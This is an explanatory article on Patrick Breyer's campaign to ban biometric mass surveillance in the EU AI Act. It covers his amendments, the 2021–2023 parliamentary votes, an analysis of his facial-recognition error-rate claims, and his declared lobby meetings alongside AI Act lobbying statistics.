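# Patrick Breyer and the EU AI Act: his campaign against biometric mass surveillance, his declared lobby meetings and the final law

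## Who is Patrick Breyer, and what did he want the AI Act to ban?

Patrick Breyer is a German jurist and digital rights activist who sat in the European Parliament from July 2019 to July 2024. He was its only member from the Pirate Party Germany, a small party that campaigns for privacy and a free internet. During his term, the European Union drafted and adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, its general law on artificial intelligence. Breyer wanted the Act to ban what campaigners call biometric mass surveillance, the use of cameras and software to recognise everyone who walks past in a public space by their face or body. He also published a list of his meetings with lobbyists.

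Breyer had worked on surveillance for fifteen years before he entered the European Parliament. He wrote his doctoral thesis, finished in 2004, on data retention, which means making phone and internet companies store records of everybody's connections in case the police later want them. The same year he became a judge in the northern state of Schleswig-Holstein. He helped found the German Pirates in 2006 and sat in the state's parliament from 2012 to 2017. He also often went to court. In 2012 and again in 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found fault with the rules on official access to phone and internet subscriber data after he filed complaints. In the European Parliament he joined the Greens/EFA group, which brings together Greens, regionalists and Pirates, and the committee for civil liberties, justice and home affairs.

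One of Breyer's lawsuits concerned iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project on border checks that included software supposed to detect lies from tiny movements in travellers' faces as they answered questions. He asked the European Research Executive Agency, which manages such grants, for the project's documents. According to the law firm De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, the agency partially released some of them in January 2019 and refused the rest. In December 2021 the EU's General Court partly annulled the refusal (case T-158/19) because the agency had not fully examined his request for the papers on the project's authorisation and had released too little about how the project was carried out.

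Breyer appealed for access to more documents. He accepted that some contained commercial secrets but argued that the public interest outweighed them. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023 (C-135/22 P) but faulted some of the lower court's reasoning. It held that researchers' duty to respect fundamental rights does not prove that they do so, and cannot justify withholding documents that would let the public check.

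### His place in the making of the law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. The proposal then goes to Parliament and to the Council, where the national governments sit. In Parliament, a committee works on the text first (two committees jointly, for the AI Act). One member, the rapporteur, leads that work, and shadow rapporteurs negotiate for the other political groups. Other members can propose amendments. The full Parliament, or plenary, then votes on a negotiating position. Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet behind closed doors in a trilogue to agree on a common text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and Parliament and the Council approved the final law in 2024.

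Breyer's committee was one of the two in charge of the AI Act, but he did not have the negotiating role of a shadow rapporteur, who leads on a file for a political group. Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page built from Parliament's own records, lists ten amendments and one plenary speech, but no post as rapporteur or shadow rapporteur. He was a shadow rapporteur on a related, non-binding text, Parliament's 2021 report on AI in criminal law, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2016(INI)*. He also coordinated his group's campaign for a ban, according to a Greens/EFA press release republished by Statewatch (2021).

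### What the ban would cover

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their face, gait or other bodily features with a database. The Commission's proposal distinguished between real-time and retrospective identification, which the Act calls "post". In real-time identification, for example, a station camera compares passing faces with a list of wanted people and alerts an officer before a match leaves the station. In retrospective identification, police might take last week's footage of a demonstration and compare the faces in it with a photo archive. The Commission's text counted "near-live" material as real-time, to stop users from evading the rules with a short delay.

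Unlocking a phone with your face is different, because the phone compares one face with one stored template to check that the user is its owner. *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023), a policy brief from the German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, makes this distinction. It describes the phone check as voluntary and confined to the device, whereas the other technique compares a face with collections such as those of the police. Breyer's group, Greens/EFA, never asked for a ban on the phone check. Its list of demands, *Fighting for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces*, keeps face unlocking legal, along with other checks that a person is who they say they are.

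Breyer also wanted the ban to cover automated behavioural surveillance, in which software can flag movements it classes as abnormal without identifying anyone. *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* (Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz et al., 2021), a study commissioned by Greens/EFA, describes a trial in Rotterdam where streetlamps with sensors were meant to pick out burglars by their movements, without recording any characteristic specific to an individual. The trial ended in March 2021 without enough data for the computer to tell suspicious paths from ordinary ones. A ban on identification alone would not cover such streetlamps.

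Ragazzi and colleagues sort the political positions into active promotion, support with safeguards, a moratorium and an outright ban. The Commission's proposal falls under support with safeguards, since it prohibited real-time identification by police but allowed exceptions. Breyer wanted an outright ban. His amendments would have removed the exceptions and extended the ban to recordings, because he argued that stored footage amounts to a "surveillance time machine" that can trace anyone's past movements.

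### His arguments and the replies

Breyer's most basic objection is that a camera cannot pick out one wanted face without first measuring all the others. In a 2024 interview with The European Conservative, *Inside the EU's Orwellian Agenda*, he argued that a government need only name specific persons and crimes to justify placing a whole country under face surveillance.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defended the proposal in a 2021 letter to critical members. According to Breyer's *AI proposal*, she argued that a few narrowly defined exceptions would serve the search for missing children and criminal suspects. Breyer answered that thousands of people are wanted for serious crimes at any time, so an exception for suspects would always be available. He is right about the scanning, but his answer on the exceptions is weaker because it leaves out safeguards in the Commission's text.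 The text limited use in time and place and required approval by a judge or an independent authority, normally in advance. The amount of scanning would depend on how strictly they interpreted the limits.

Another concern is the chilling effect, the idea that people who feel watched stop behaving freely. In *Why we must stop biometric surveillance in the EU* (Breyer and Jakubowska, 2021), a conversation with Ella Jakubowska of the digital rights network EDRi, Breyer pointed out that you can leave your phone at home but not your face. He cited reports from Belgrade, without figures, of citizens who stayed away from protests for fear of ending up in a police database.

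A post on the blog EU Law Analysis (2025) gives the opposing view. In 2002, the head of Privacy International called a poster announcing cameras on London buses "acutely disturbing", but two decades later most people accept CCTV as a tool for solving crimes. Breyer also uses CCTV as an example, but of an exceptional measure that became normal and could no longer be reined in. Both accounts can be true. We can't tell from people's acceptance of cameras whether they behave differently in front of them, and ordinary cameras don't identify the people they film.

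Germany's federal police, quoted in a paper of the Bundestag, the German parliament, hoped that behavioural surveillance software could reveal an attacker before a planned attack. Breyer replied that such software punishes people for being different, because the alarm goes off when someone's behaviour departs from the crowd's.

Breyer argued that facial recognition discriminates in two ways. He said developers train the software mostly on pictures of white men, so it misidentifies people with darker skin more often, especially women. He also said police tend to use such systems where they already watch closely, such as in migrant communities. London's Metropolitan Police responded to the first argument, telling Fortune (2020) that its internal studies had found no difference in how the algorithm behaves across ethnicities. These studies are weak evidence because the force was assessing a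 system it uses. Breyer's evidence also has a gap, because the Gender Shades project he linked to tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photo, not software that matches faces. The Met's reply doesn't address his second argument, which would hold even if the algorithm were equally accurate for all ethnicities.

Breyer's most repeated objection was false alarms. Governments answered that the rates were low. The Met put its false positives at 0.1%, and the German interior ministry called its own "minimal". Police also stress that a machine does not arrest anyone. *Biometric face recognition as a police search tool*, the European Crime Prevention Network's account of a German police trial, describes a false-alarm rate of 0.1% as manageable and leaves the final decision to a person. It adds that someone in a public place can be out of reach within a minute, which leaves little time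 for that decision.

### Is the error rate really 99%?

Breyer gave a far higher figure for the errors, and his wording changed over time. In April 2021, he said in *Majority of Respondents to European Poll and Greens/EFA Call on Commission* that innocent citizens fall under suspicion "in up to 99% of cases". In 2022, his *EU governments open the door for biometric mass surveillance in public spaces* cited "error rates (false positives) of up to 99%". In his June 2023 plenary speech, published as *Artificial intelligence*, he told Parliament that up to 99% of citizens had been falsely reported as suspects.

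An invented example shows how much these claims differ. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station and 10 of them are wanted. The system finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Wanted | Not wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 99,890 | about 99,891 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

About 100 of the 109 alarms are false, or 92%, yet only one innocent passer-by in a thousand set off an alarm. The police can cite 0.1% and their critics 92%, and both figures are correct. They differ so much because wanted people are rare. If only one of the 100,000 were wanted, and the system found that person, there would be about 100 false alarms and one true one, which gives Breyer's 99%. heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance* explains this in the same way, citing the risk researcher Gerd Gigerenzer and the political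 scientist Vera Wilde. It adds that operators who tune a system to give fewer false alarms will miss more wanted people.

So 99% is believable as a share of alarms. The 2023 speech gave it as a share of citizens, which is wrong, because in the example that would mean 99,000 people reported in a single day. The term "error rate" is ambiguous and easily misread as a share of citizens.

The source of the number is unclear. The footnote to the 2021 statement reads "Scientific analysis (in German)", with no author or title. A similar figure had already appeared in 2018, when the campaign group Big Brother Watch put the Met's failure rate at 98% of the system's matches, according to ITPro's *Facial recognition technology is "dangerously inaccurate"*. Fortune reported the Met's 0.1% alongside an independent evaluation that found 81% inaccuracy. The two figures are compatible if the 81% is a share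 of alarms.

The best-known German test of facial recognition took place at Berlin's Südkreuz station, where the federal police recruited 300 volunteers to act as wanted persons. According to the interior ministry, as reported by DW, the system spotted 80% of them and wrongly flagged one person in a thousand. In *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz*, a set of written questions to the government, critics in the Bundestag applied a higher false-alarm rate of 0.67% to the station's 90,000 daily users and calculated that about 600 people would be wrongly flagged each day. They also cited a federal police estimate of 1,020 false hits a day among only 15,000 people, with 15 cameras and several recognition systems linked so that a match from any one of them counted.

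The trial used volunteers in place of criminals, so it could not measure what share of alarms would be false in real use. That share depends on how many wanted people the system finds. With 600 false alarms a day, it would be at least 99% if the system found six or fewer wanted people a day. At the ministry's rate, there would be 90 false alarms a day, and the share would reach 99% only if the system found fewer than one wanted person a day.

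Software has improved since then. *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police* (2026) reports that the Federal Criminal Police Office introduced a new system in September 2024, and that its chief, Holger Münch, put the error rate below 1%. That system searches photo archives for a suspect whose picture the police already hold, so the figure may not apply to live cameras. If it did, an error rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 passers-by. At 0.001%, the station in the example would see one false alarm for every nine correct ones, though heise online's experts still consider that rate dangerous when authorities screen a whole population. Breyer's argument about false alarms therefore gets weaker as the software improves, but his objection to scanning everyone does not depend on the error rate.

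## How did he campaign, and what did Parliament vote for?

Breyer started campaigning on the AI Act before the Commission proposed it. On 13 April 2021 the press reported on a leaked draft, and two days later he and 39 other members of Parliament wrote to Commission President von der Leyen and five of her colleagues. They welcomed the draft's ban on indiscriminate surveillance, but they thought its wording would make it useless because it referred to systems affecting "all natural persons", and no camera network watches everyone on Earth.

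They protested most strongly against an exemption for public authorities, and companies working on their behalf, when they acted to safeguard public security. Governments nearly always justify mass surveillance with public security, so the exemption would have lifted the ban where it was most needed. The members added that courts had repeatedly struck down laws on bulk data processing in this field, such as the Data Retention Directive, an EU law on the kind of storage Breyer had written his thesis about.

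The draft also had separate articles on biometric identification in public spaces. The members feared that these would give the police a legal basis they did not yet have. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts the processing of biometric data, and a newer law that set conditions for face surveillance could be read as permitting it. The members asked the Commission to state clearly that the AI Act would apply in addition to data protection law and not replace it.

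A second letter followed on 16 April, and Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021) counts 61 signatories across the two. They came from well beyond Breyer's own group and included Greens, the Left, liberals from Renew Europe, Social Democrats (S&D) and members of the nationalist Identity and Democracy group. The campaign's list of groups does not mention the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that later led the opposition to a full ban. Some who signed Breyer's letter later played a larger part in the AI Act than he did, including the liberal Svenja Hahn, who became a shadow rapporteur.

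### Von der Leyen's reply

Von der Leyen (2021) answered on 10 May, after the Commission had published its proposal. She told Breyer that the leaked document did not reflect the Commission's final position. She agreed with some of his arguments, including that there was a risk of a chilling effect.

She still wanted exceptions that would let police use real-time identification to search for specific victims of crime, respond to a terrorist threat, or find the perpetrators of serious crimes listed in the EU's European Arrest Warrant legislation. A country would first need rules in its national law for any of these uses. Every remote identification system, including those for recordings, would count as high-risk. An outside body would have to assess it in advance, and human checks would follow the "four eyes" principle, under which a second person confirms the first one's decision.

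In reply to the members' fear about a legal basis, she said the Act would complement data protection law without replacing or weakening it. The proposal was less clear. Its recital 23 (recitals explain a law's purpose before the binding articles) called the rules on real-time police use *lex specialis*, a special rule that takes precedence over a general one, in this case the provision on biometric data in the EU's directive on data protection in policing. Police could not use the directive to justify something the AI Act forbade, but for the permitted uses the Act would take the directive's place. The members' worry therefore had some support in the text, although the need for a national law was a real obstacle to any new surveillance.

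Von der Leyen had mentioned that such technology could help visually impaired people, but Breyer pointed out that nobody was asking to ban that use. He also complained that she had given no example of face surveillance finding a missing child or a terrorist. She had offered transparency rules for software that reads emotions or sorts people into categories, and he called these rules clearly inadequate.

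### The wider campaign

Breyer ended his answer by asking people to sign a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal EU petition to which the Commission must respond if a million people sign. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that included EDRi, Privacy International, the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club and the French group La Quadrature du Net, ran the initiative. The coalition had collected almost 50,000 signatures by mid-April 2021 and listed Breyer as one of four supporting members of Parliament. In June 2023 he spoke of a petition by 250,000 citizens, still far from a million.

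Two data protection bodies joined the call for a ban on 18 June 2021. The European Data Protection Board brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. *EDPB/EDPS Joint Opinion on Commission’s AI Proposal* (Pingen, 2021) reports that they wanted a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, in any context. The ban would cover features ranging from faces and gait to keystrokes and "behavioural signals", so it was about as broad as what Breyer wanted. Their support probably helped his side more than another letter from members would have, because they apply the existing rules and nobody could easily dismiss them as activists.

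### The resolution of October 2021

Parliament first voted on the question in a resolution on AI in criminal law, drafted by the Bulgarian Social Democrat Petar Vitanov. Breyer was the shadow rapporteur for Greens/EFA. Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* reports that on 5 October 2021 members rejected amendments from part of the EPP that would have removed the call for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Parltrack records that the resolution then passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. Computer Weekly reported that EDRi hoped the non-binding text would influence the debate on the AI Act.

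Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* presented the result as a victory, and Breyer called it a "breakthrough moment". The resolution itself, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), is more mixed. Its strictest demand is a permanent prohibition on automated recognition in public of features *other* than the face, such as gait, voice and behavioural signals. For facial recognition by police, Parliament asked only for a moratorium, with an exception for identifying victims of crime. The moratorium would last until the technology met four conditions:

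- technical standards that fully respect fundamental rights
- results free of bias and discrimination
- strict legal safeguards and democratic oversight
- empirical evidence that the technology is necessary and proportionate

The ban reported in the headlines comes from another paragraph, in which Parliament asked the Commission to prohibit any processing of biometric data for law enforcement "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". This wording did not settle the main dispute. Breyer considered even a live camera search for one missing child to be mass surveillance, but someone who favoured exceptions could call that search targeted and still vote for the paragraph.

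Two other passages closely match Breyer's earlier work. In the paragraph with the ban, Parliament also expresses "strong concern" about iBorderCtrl, the lie-detection project he was suing over, and asks the Commission to stop funding research likely to result in indiscriminate mass surveillance. A recital contains the valid version of his error-rate argument, which is about the share of alerts that are false.

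### The Greens/EFA study

Later that month Greens/EFA presented the study by Ragazzi and colleagues. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the group, had commissioned it, and Breyer promoted it as coordinator of the campaign. The researchers, from universities in the Netherlands and Britain, provided an overview of systems in use across Europe and case studies from five countries.

The researchers found several projects that had gone ahead without a clear legal basis. In 2017 the airport police in Brussels got four cameras linked to facial recognition software without the knowledge of Belgium's supervisory body for police data, which later ruled that the use did not meet the legal conditions. In France, a court stopped facial recognition at two high schools, in Nice and Marseille, because pupils cannot freely consent to something their school asks of them. In Germany, authorities often justified new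 systems as tests, and the researchers argued that repeated tests make surveillance seem normal.

The Hamburg case shows why campaigners cared about recordings. Police there used facial recognition software in connection with the 2017 protests against the G20 summit, with a database covering 100,000 people who were in the city at the time. According to the study, the technology can reveal who took part in gatherings and even their political or religious commitments. Ragazzi and colleagues recommended banning both live identification and identification from recordings. They concluded that using recordings can do more harm, because police can pool material from many sources.

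Breyer announced the study under the title *Greens/EFA study reveals alarming expansion of Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe*. The researchers are less alarmed in their summary, where they describe the existing uses as "primarily experimental and localised" and see a greater danger in the future, when authorities might connect live cameras to the large biometric databases they are building. The researchers are also not entirely consistent on recordings, because they recommend a ban on retrospective identification but write elsewhere that forensic use of facial recognition is not in itself remote biometric identification. The group that paid for the study was already campaigning for a ban, so the case studies are better evidence than the recommendations.

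### His ten amendments

Members could propose changes to the AI Act itself in 2022. Parltrack lists ten committee amendments under Breyer's name, all dated 13 June 2022 and all about biometric identification. Nine of them would have changed recitals:

- **The exceptions.** He replaced the recital that described the three permitted uses with a plain statement that remote biometric identification should be prohibited. This version was no longer limited to the police. He deleted the three recitals after it, on limits in time and place, on authorisation by a judge or independent authority, and on each country's freedom to allow the exceptions or not. Without exceptions, none of them would have had a purpose.
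- **Recordings.** He removed the distinction between real-time and retrospective identification from the recitals. Where the Commission wanted to class both as high-risk, he wrote that both undermine the essence of fundamental rights and "must be prohibited".
- **Consent.** A shop or a station could not have escaped the definition by putting up a warning sign, or by enrolling people in the system beforehand.
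- **The legal basis.** He added that the Act was not intended to provide a legal basis for processing personal data under the policing directive, the point on which von der Leyen's assurance had not satisfied him.

The tenth amendment deleted the definition of a real-time system from Article 3. It was the only one that touched a binding article.

None of Breyer's ten amendments changed Article 5, which contained the ban and its exceptions. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they do not prohibit anything. If Parliament had adopted only his proposals, Article 5 would still have allowed the three exceptions, contradicting the recitals, and would have used the term "real-time" without a definition. His amendments needed matching changes to Article 5 from other members. None of the ten dealt with behavioural surveillance, although he wanted to ban that too.

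Breyer seems to have acted alone on the definition. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), prepared for the committee vote, lists only his name for that deletion. Parltrack does not show whether anyone co-signed the nine changes to the recitals. The Greens' main amendments carry the names of Kim van Sparrentak, Sergey Lagodinsky, Alexandra Geese and Alviina Alametsä, who had all signed his 2021 letter. These four took a different approach to the definitions, proposing to reword the one for real-time systems and delete the one for retrospective systems.

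The committees had little reason to vote on Breyer's amendments one by one. The negotiators had merged many of the thousands of proposed amendments into compromise amendments, and when a compromise passes, the proposals it replaces fall without a vote. According to the voting list, Breyer's deletion would fall if compromise 12 passed, and at least four of his recital changes would fall if compromise 11 passed.

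Some of his language may still have made it into the text the committees approved. He had written that face surveillance gives those who deploy it "a position of uncontrollable power", and Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote* quotes the same words from that text. Other members may have proposed them too, so the match is only weak evidence of his influence.

### The votes of 2023

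The two committees voted on 11 May 2023. Biometric Update gives the result as 57 to 36, with 10 abstentions. The committees supported a ban on live identification in public and required a judge's prior approval for searching recordings. Breyer called the result a "historic breakthrough", but objected that behavioural surveillance would stay legal and wanted the plenary to close that gap.

Both sides tried to change the text before the plenary vote. The EPP, which had lost in committee, proposed a return to exceptions like the Commission's. Members of the liberal, Social Democrat, Green and Left groups proposed an additional ban on automated behavioural surveillance. In *AI Act* (2023), a statement published on 7 June, Breyer warned that France and Hamburg were planning such surveillance. He also dismissed the court order in the EPP's proposal as "a mere formality".

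The debate on 13 June was about the drawbacks of a full ban. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying* quotes the complaint that groups on the left, and even in the centre, were refusing to use AI to protect children, catch criminals and prevent terrorism. Breyer replied that live face surveillance had never prevented a terrorist attack. Even if that was true, it did not settle the matter, because the exceptions also covered missing children and suspects after a crime, and few European police forces had used live identification long enough to show whether it worked.

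On 14 June the plenary rejected all the EPP's amendments for exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. It also rejected the ban on behavioural surveillance, by 306 votes to 277 with 38 abstentions, as Breyer reported in *Historic vote* (2023). Fifteen members switching from no to yes would have reversed that result. The whole text then passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The large majority is weak evidence of support for the ban on face surveillance, because the AI Act covered far more. Brando Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs, said that a very large majority of the EPP had voted for the text after losing on the exceptions.

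### What Parliament's position banned

Parliament voted for a blanket ban on live identification in public spaces (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*). It also voted to ban retrospective identification from recordings, except when law enforcement needed it to prosecute serious crimes and a judge had authorised it (Pingen, 2023, *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*). Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act*, written from the campaigners' side, therefore describes "all live, and most retrospective" uses as prohibited.

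| | Commission's proposal | Aim of Breyer's amendments | Parliament's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Ban with three exceptions | Full ban | Full ban |
| Live identification by others | No ban, high-risk rules | Full ban | Full ban |
| Identification from recordings | No ban, high-risk rules | Full ban | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's authorisation |
| Behavioural surveillance | No ban | Not part of the ten | No ban |

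Besides cameras that identify passers-by, Parliament voted to ban software that sorts people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or political orientation, a ban requested in the April 2021 letter. It also voted to ban predictive policing, the untargeted collection of face images from the internet or CCTV to build databases, and emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools.

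In their letter two years earlier, Breyer and his co-signatories had also asked for clarity on data protection. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), includes a new recital stating that the Act does not seek to affect existing EU law on the processing of personal data.

Parliament adopted the position Breyer had demanded on live identification, but he got less on recordings. In a case like Hamburg, his amendments would have barred the police from searching the footage for faces at all, while Parliament's text would have let them ask a judge for permission if they were prosecuting serious crimes. When the conservatives proposed requiring a court order for live cameras, Breyer had called such an order a mere formality, but his statement after the vote did not mention that searches of recordings would now depend on one. Dragoş Tudorache, the other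 rapporteur, told reporters that allowing use with court authorisation made the text balanced. The first trilogue began that evening.

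## Whom did he declare meeting, and what do the records show about AI Act lobbying?

Companies, trade associations and campaign groups all tried to influence the AI Act, and members of Parliament declared some of their meetings with these groups by publishing them on Parliament's website or their own. Patrick Breyer's *Lobby Meetings*, a table on his website, lists each meeting's date, title, topic, partner, member and assistant, along with his role on the file. Its ten visible entries run from 11 March 2022 to 4 May 2023, and none concerns the AI Act.

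| Date | Topic | Partner | Role entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2022 | Digital Services Act | Corporate Europe Observatory | Rapporteur |
| 14 March 2022 | Chat control | Global Encryption Coalition Steering Committee | None |
| 19 May 2022 | Chat control | 18 organisations | None |
| 1 July 2022 | Electoral law reform | Mehr Demokratie | Member |
| 6 September 2022 | Chat control | An unnamed NGO | Member |
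| 27 September 2022 | Chat control | Chaos Computer Club, EDRi, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte | Shadow rapporteur |
| 12 January 2023 | Network fees | German Broadband Association | Member |
| 1 February 2023 | Chat control | Inhope | Member, shadow rapporteur |
| 24 April 2023 | Chat control | ECPAT Deutschland | Shadow rapporteur |
| 4 May 2023 | Chat control | Meta | Shadow rapporteur |

Seven of the ten meetings were about chat control, the critics' name for EU proposals to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Breyer opposed the scanning, as did most of the groups he met about it. The largest meeting included 18 organisations, among them EDRi, the trade association Digital Europe and the encrypted email provider Proton. But he also met Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, and two organisations that work against child sexual abuse, Inhope and ECPAT Deutschland.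 The other three meetings were about the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), electoral law, and the idea that large internet companies should pay network operators a "fair contribution".

The first entry is wrongly titled "Meeting with Industry", since the partner, Corporate Europe Observatory, campaigns against corporate lobbying. Seven weeks before the meeting, the group had published a study of tech companies' lobbying on the Digital Services Act, which counted 613 meetings with members of Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *A report by Corporate Europe Observatory highlights weight of lobbying in DSA*. A search of Breyer's meeting titles for "industry" would return this entry but not the one for Meta.

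The table may come directly from Breyer's calendar. According to Greens/EFA's *Transparency of Meetings with Lobbyists* (2015), the group was the first in Parliament to publish lobby meetings automatically, with a tool that copies them from members' calendars to their websites the next day. It is unclear whether Breyer used this tool, but titles such as "Award BREKO" and "Meeting Inhope CSAM" look like calendar entries.

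### What he had to declare

Parliament adopted its disclosure rule in January 2019. *Explanatory on Methodology and Disclaimer*, by Transparency International EU, the anti-corruption organisation's Brussels office, quotes the text. The rule recommends that members publish all scheduled meetings with interest representatives online (they "should"), but requires rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs to do so "for each report" (they "shall"). These office-holders had to publish their meetings before the committee vote, and any later ones before the plenary vote. If a meeting took place too close to a vote for that, they had until the end of the following week.

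Parliament extended the obligation to all members and their assistants in September 2023 (Euronews, 2025). It has applied to every member since November 2023, according to *Methodology & caveats* on MP of the Week, a website that analyses members' declarations.

Breyer had none of these roles on the AI Act, so he did not have to declare meetings about it until November 2023, and the negotiators reached their final deal the following month. He was a shadow rapporteur on chat control and had to declare his meetings on it, which probably explains much of the list's focus on that subject.

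As shadow rapporteur, he did have to declare meetings about the 2021 resolution on AI in criminal law. Parliament voted on it five months before his earliest visible entry, so any meetings he declared about it would be older than those in the table.

### Why the AI Act may be missing

Breyer may have held no scheduled meetings with lobbyists on the AI Act. This is easy to believe for companies, because his position was well known and a firm that wanted to change the text had more to gain from meeting the members negotiating it. It is harder to believe for campaigners, since he coordinated his group's campaign for a ban and publicly supported Reclaim Your Face. But people who already work together can write letters and plan events without arranging a lobby meeting.

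He may also have held meetings and left them out, which the rule allowed, but the table gives some evidence against this. Three entries list his role only as "Member", and he seems to have published them without any obligation. Two of them, on electoral law and network fees, have nothing to do with chat control. If he declared an award from a broadband association, he would probably have declared a formal meeting about facial recognition too, although three entries are limited evidence of his habits.

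The remaining possibility is that he declared such meetings but they are not among the ten visible entries. Those entries cover fourteen months of a five-year term. They include the month he tabled his amendments and end a week before the committee vote, so they span much of the committee's work on the AI Act. They do not cover the period of his 2021 letters, the plenary vote or the trilogue.

Ten entries are also few for a member of his group. *The Elephant in the Room* (Teixeira, Hinds and Pearson, 2022), a Transparency International EU study of 28,344 meetings declared from July 2019 to June 2022, found that Greens/EFA members who published their meetings had declared an average of 111.8 each, or about 37 a year. A Transparency International EU press release gives 111.8 as the yearly figure, but this cannot be right, because the group's roughly 70 members would then have declared more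 than 23,000 of the 28,344 meetings. At 37 a year, a typical member would have declared about 43 meetings in the time Breyer's ten entries cover. Either he met far fewer lobbyists than his colleagues, or the table is only part of his record.

The starting date could have a technical cause. MP of the Week mentions that a format change in March 2022 affects older data on declared meetings, and Breyer's earliest visible entry is from that month. This may be a coincidence, as nothing shows that his table draws on Parliament's data. Integrity Watch EU's *Parliament meetings* database, which goes back to July 2019, should also include any further declarations on Parliament's website.

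The ten entries therefore cannot show that Breyer met nobody about the AI Act, and they are no evidence that he hid anything.

### What other members declared

Members who negotiated the AI Act did have to declare their meetings on it. One was Axel Voss, a German EPP member and shadow rapporteur. He also drafted the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), which proposed changes to the Act.

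Transparency International EU's list of meetings with one business association, SME Europe, includes four on AI that Voss declared. In April 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, he met the association together with the Center for Data Innovation and the Brussels office of CLAIRE. He declared two more meetings in 2021, one of them on AI in the health sector. On 7 September 2022 he met SME Europe as shadow rapporteur and listed the subject only as "AI Act", which could refer to a ban on facial recognition or to paperwork for small firms. The list covers only one organisation, so his total number of meetings on AI may be much higher.

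*Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory's study of lobbying on the AI Act, counted such meetings across the whole Parliament, using declarations that Parltrack collected as available on 12 October 2023. Members had declared 12,924 meetings that year, of which 277 were about AI. Of the AI meetings, 225 took place before Parliament adopted its position in June. Industry and trade associations accounted for 185 of the 277, or two-thirds, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Civil society groups accounted for about 10%, down from 13%.

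Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most meetings. The busiest month was March 2023, when 67 meetings took place and the two rapporteurs proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had seven meetings during the year, four of them that month.

The researchers found these meetings by searching each entry's title and related-matters field for "AI", "artificial intelligence" and similar phrases in any language. The search would include a meeting like Voss's on AI in health, even if nobody there mentioned the AI Act, but miss one on facial recognition if the member had entered only "biometrics". The 277 are therefore meetings on AI in general, although a Corporate Europe Observatory press release describes them as meetings on the AI Act. The study does not break down the total by member, so it does not show how many the rapporteurs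 declared.

The public also can't easily find out what was discussed, because freedom of information rules let people request minutes from the Commission but not from individual members of Parliament. Kim van Sparrentak, Breyer's colleague in Greens/EFA, was one of the few members who described their meetings. She told the researchers that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT to her and asked for "flexibility", and that members of Microsoft's ethics team had argued for voluntary commitments.

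### 86% or 78%?

Commissioners and senior Commission officials have had to publish their lobby meetings since 2014. *Byte by byte* counted 97 such meetings on AI in 2023. Industry and trade associations took part in 84, civil society in twelve and academics or research institutes in one. Google had ten, nearly as many as all civil society groups combined. Industry's share was just under 87%, though Corporate Europe Observatory's December 2023 statement *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* gives it as 86%.

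Three months later, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the corporate share for the same year at 78%, without explaining the change. A press release from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) instead gives 78% as the share of senior officials who met industry, which is a different claim because one official can hold many meetings.

The most likely explanation is that the later figure covers the whole year. *Byte by byte* came out during the trilogue, so it could not include the last weeks of 2023. For the share to fall from 84 of 97 to 78%, the rest of the year (or late entries) would have had to add at least 11 meetings if none were with industry, or about 30 if half were. Thirty meetings is a lot for a few weeks, given that the first 97 were spread over most of a year. The group may instead have changed its categories, since moving eight of the 84 meetings out of the industry column would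 also lower the share to 78%.

The 86% figure is the better one to use because the number of meetings behind it is public, though it does not cover the full year. By either figure, industry had more than three-quarters of the meetings. Both figures measure access. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group with a declared aim of reducing corporate influence, goes further and concludes that the companies "undermined" the AI Act, but a count of meetings cannot show which of them changed anybody's mind.

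### Was the lobbying about biometrics?

Most of the lobbying that Corporate Europe Observatory documented was about other parts of the AI Act. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), an earlier study for the group, drew on internal documents and interviews with about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts. Several interviewees said Big Tech lobbyists were working full-time on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can serve many uses. Google and Microsoft wanted the obligations to fall on the companies that put such systems to a particular use, rather than on their developers.

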